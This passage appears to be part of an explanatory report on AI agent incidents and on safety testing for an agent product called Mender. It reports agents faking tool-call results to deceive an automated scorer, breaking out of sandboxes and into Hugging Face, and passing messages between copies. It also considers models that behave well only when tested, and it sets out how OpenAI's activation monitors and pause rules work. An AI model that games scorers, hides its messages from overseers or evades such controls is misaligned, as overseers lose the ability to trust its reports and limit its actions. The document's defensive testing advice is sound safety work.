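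Even so, the group's projects mostly had the same aim of fooling the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool-call results, which Wijk and colleagues describe as small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason for interfering with transcripts was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people.

The investigators acknowledge that these conclusions are uncertain. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

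An overzealous agent tries to get around a restriction mainly when it blocks the agent's task. Developers can make this less likely by removing impossible tasks, stating exactly what is in scope and rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't finish. The share of unsolved tasks on the agents' message board suggests that these steps would help a lot. They wouldn't prevent every attempt, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

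A model with its own aims might seek access even if its assigned task was easy. It would also have a reason to behave well in tests, so a clean test record would be weaker evidence of safety. The incidents don't show that such a model exists, but they aren't good evidence that none does, because investigators found most of these agents through conspicuous behaviour. An enforced allowlist works the same way whatever the model's motives are.

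Newer models may be less reckless. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. Even a 30% rate would be far too high for a service that runs as many copies as Mender.

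### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the internal research model and locked away its weights. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

It then rebuilt its isolation on the assumption that agents will defeat some of it. It removed the package store from the research environment where the agents had been working. It also no longer allows high-risk work to reach the internet, even through another service. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this rule, one around each sandbox and one around the larger system.

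OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

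If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff at once. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the detectors. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. A faster alarm would not have changed that decision, but a rule requiring them to justify continuing might have.

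### Testing Mender against itself

Mender's owners should first check that every restriction exists outside the prompt. An ordinary program can take the model's place and try to open a web page from the test machine, read another customer's files and call a tool that isn't on the list. The first of these checks would have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration in a few seconds. The owners should repeat the checks automatically every day, because engineers keep changing the system.

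They should next look for places where one copy of Mender can leave something that another will read. The bug list is already one. If Mender can attach free text to a bug report, it can pass a message to the next copy that reads the report, and the list could become a message board like the one in OpenAI's package store. The four fixed messages that protect against hijackers would help here too. Code edits can carry much more information, so a person should review them before other copies see them.

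The owners can also test what Mender does when it can't complete a task. They could give it 10,000 unfixable bugs on machines with no outside connection, and leave a fake password and an apparent way out within reach. Ideally, Mender would report each bug as unfixable and use neither the password nor the way out. The owners should run the test with and without the product's standing instructions to find out how much Mender's behavior depends on them.

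Even if Mender never went out of bounds in 10,000 attempts, the rule of three would only put the true rate below about 0.03%. If 1% of Mender's 20 million monthly requests were impossible to fulfil, up to 60 of those 200,000 requests could still lead it out of bounds each month at that rate. The owners can't establish safety at that scale through testing alone, so they need enforced limits that hold when Mender misbehaves.

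The owners could test the limits by asking the unrestricted version to attack a copy of its own sandbox, then fixing any flaws it finds. The copy must sit on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, because the attack may succeed. OpenAI is developing similar automated tests with its own models. A model with better hacking skills may find flaws that its predecessor missed, so the owners should repeat the test before each upgrade.

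The hardest harm to test for is harm Mender could do through its permitted work. The owners could ask engineers to write 100 repairs that each contain a deliberate flaw, mix them with Mender's real repairs, and count how many the usual reviewers catch before anyone installs them. If reviewers missed 40, they would also miss about 40% of any flawed repairs Mender made deliberately. The owners could then require a second reviewer for code that handles passwords or payments, and keep Mender away from projects where nobody has time to read its edits.
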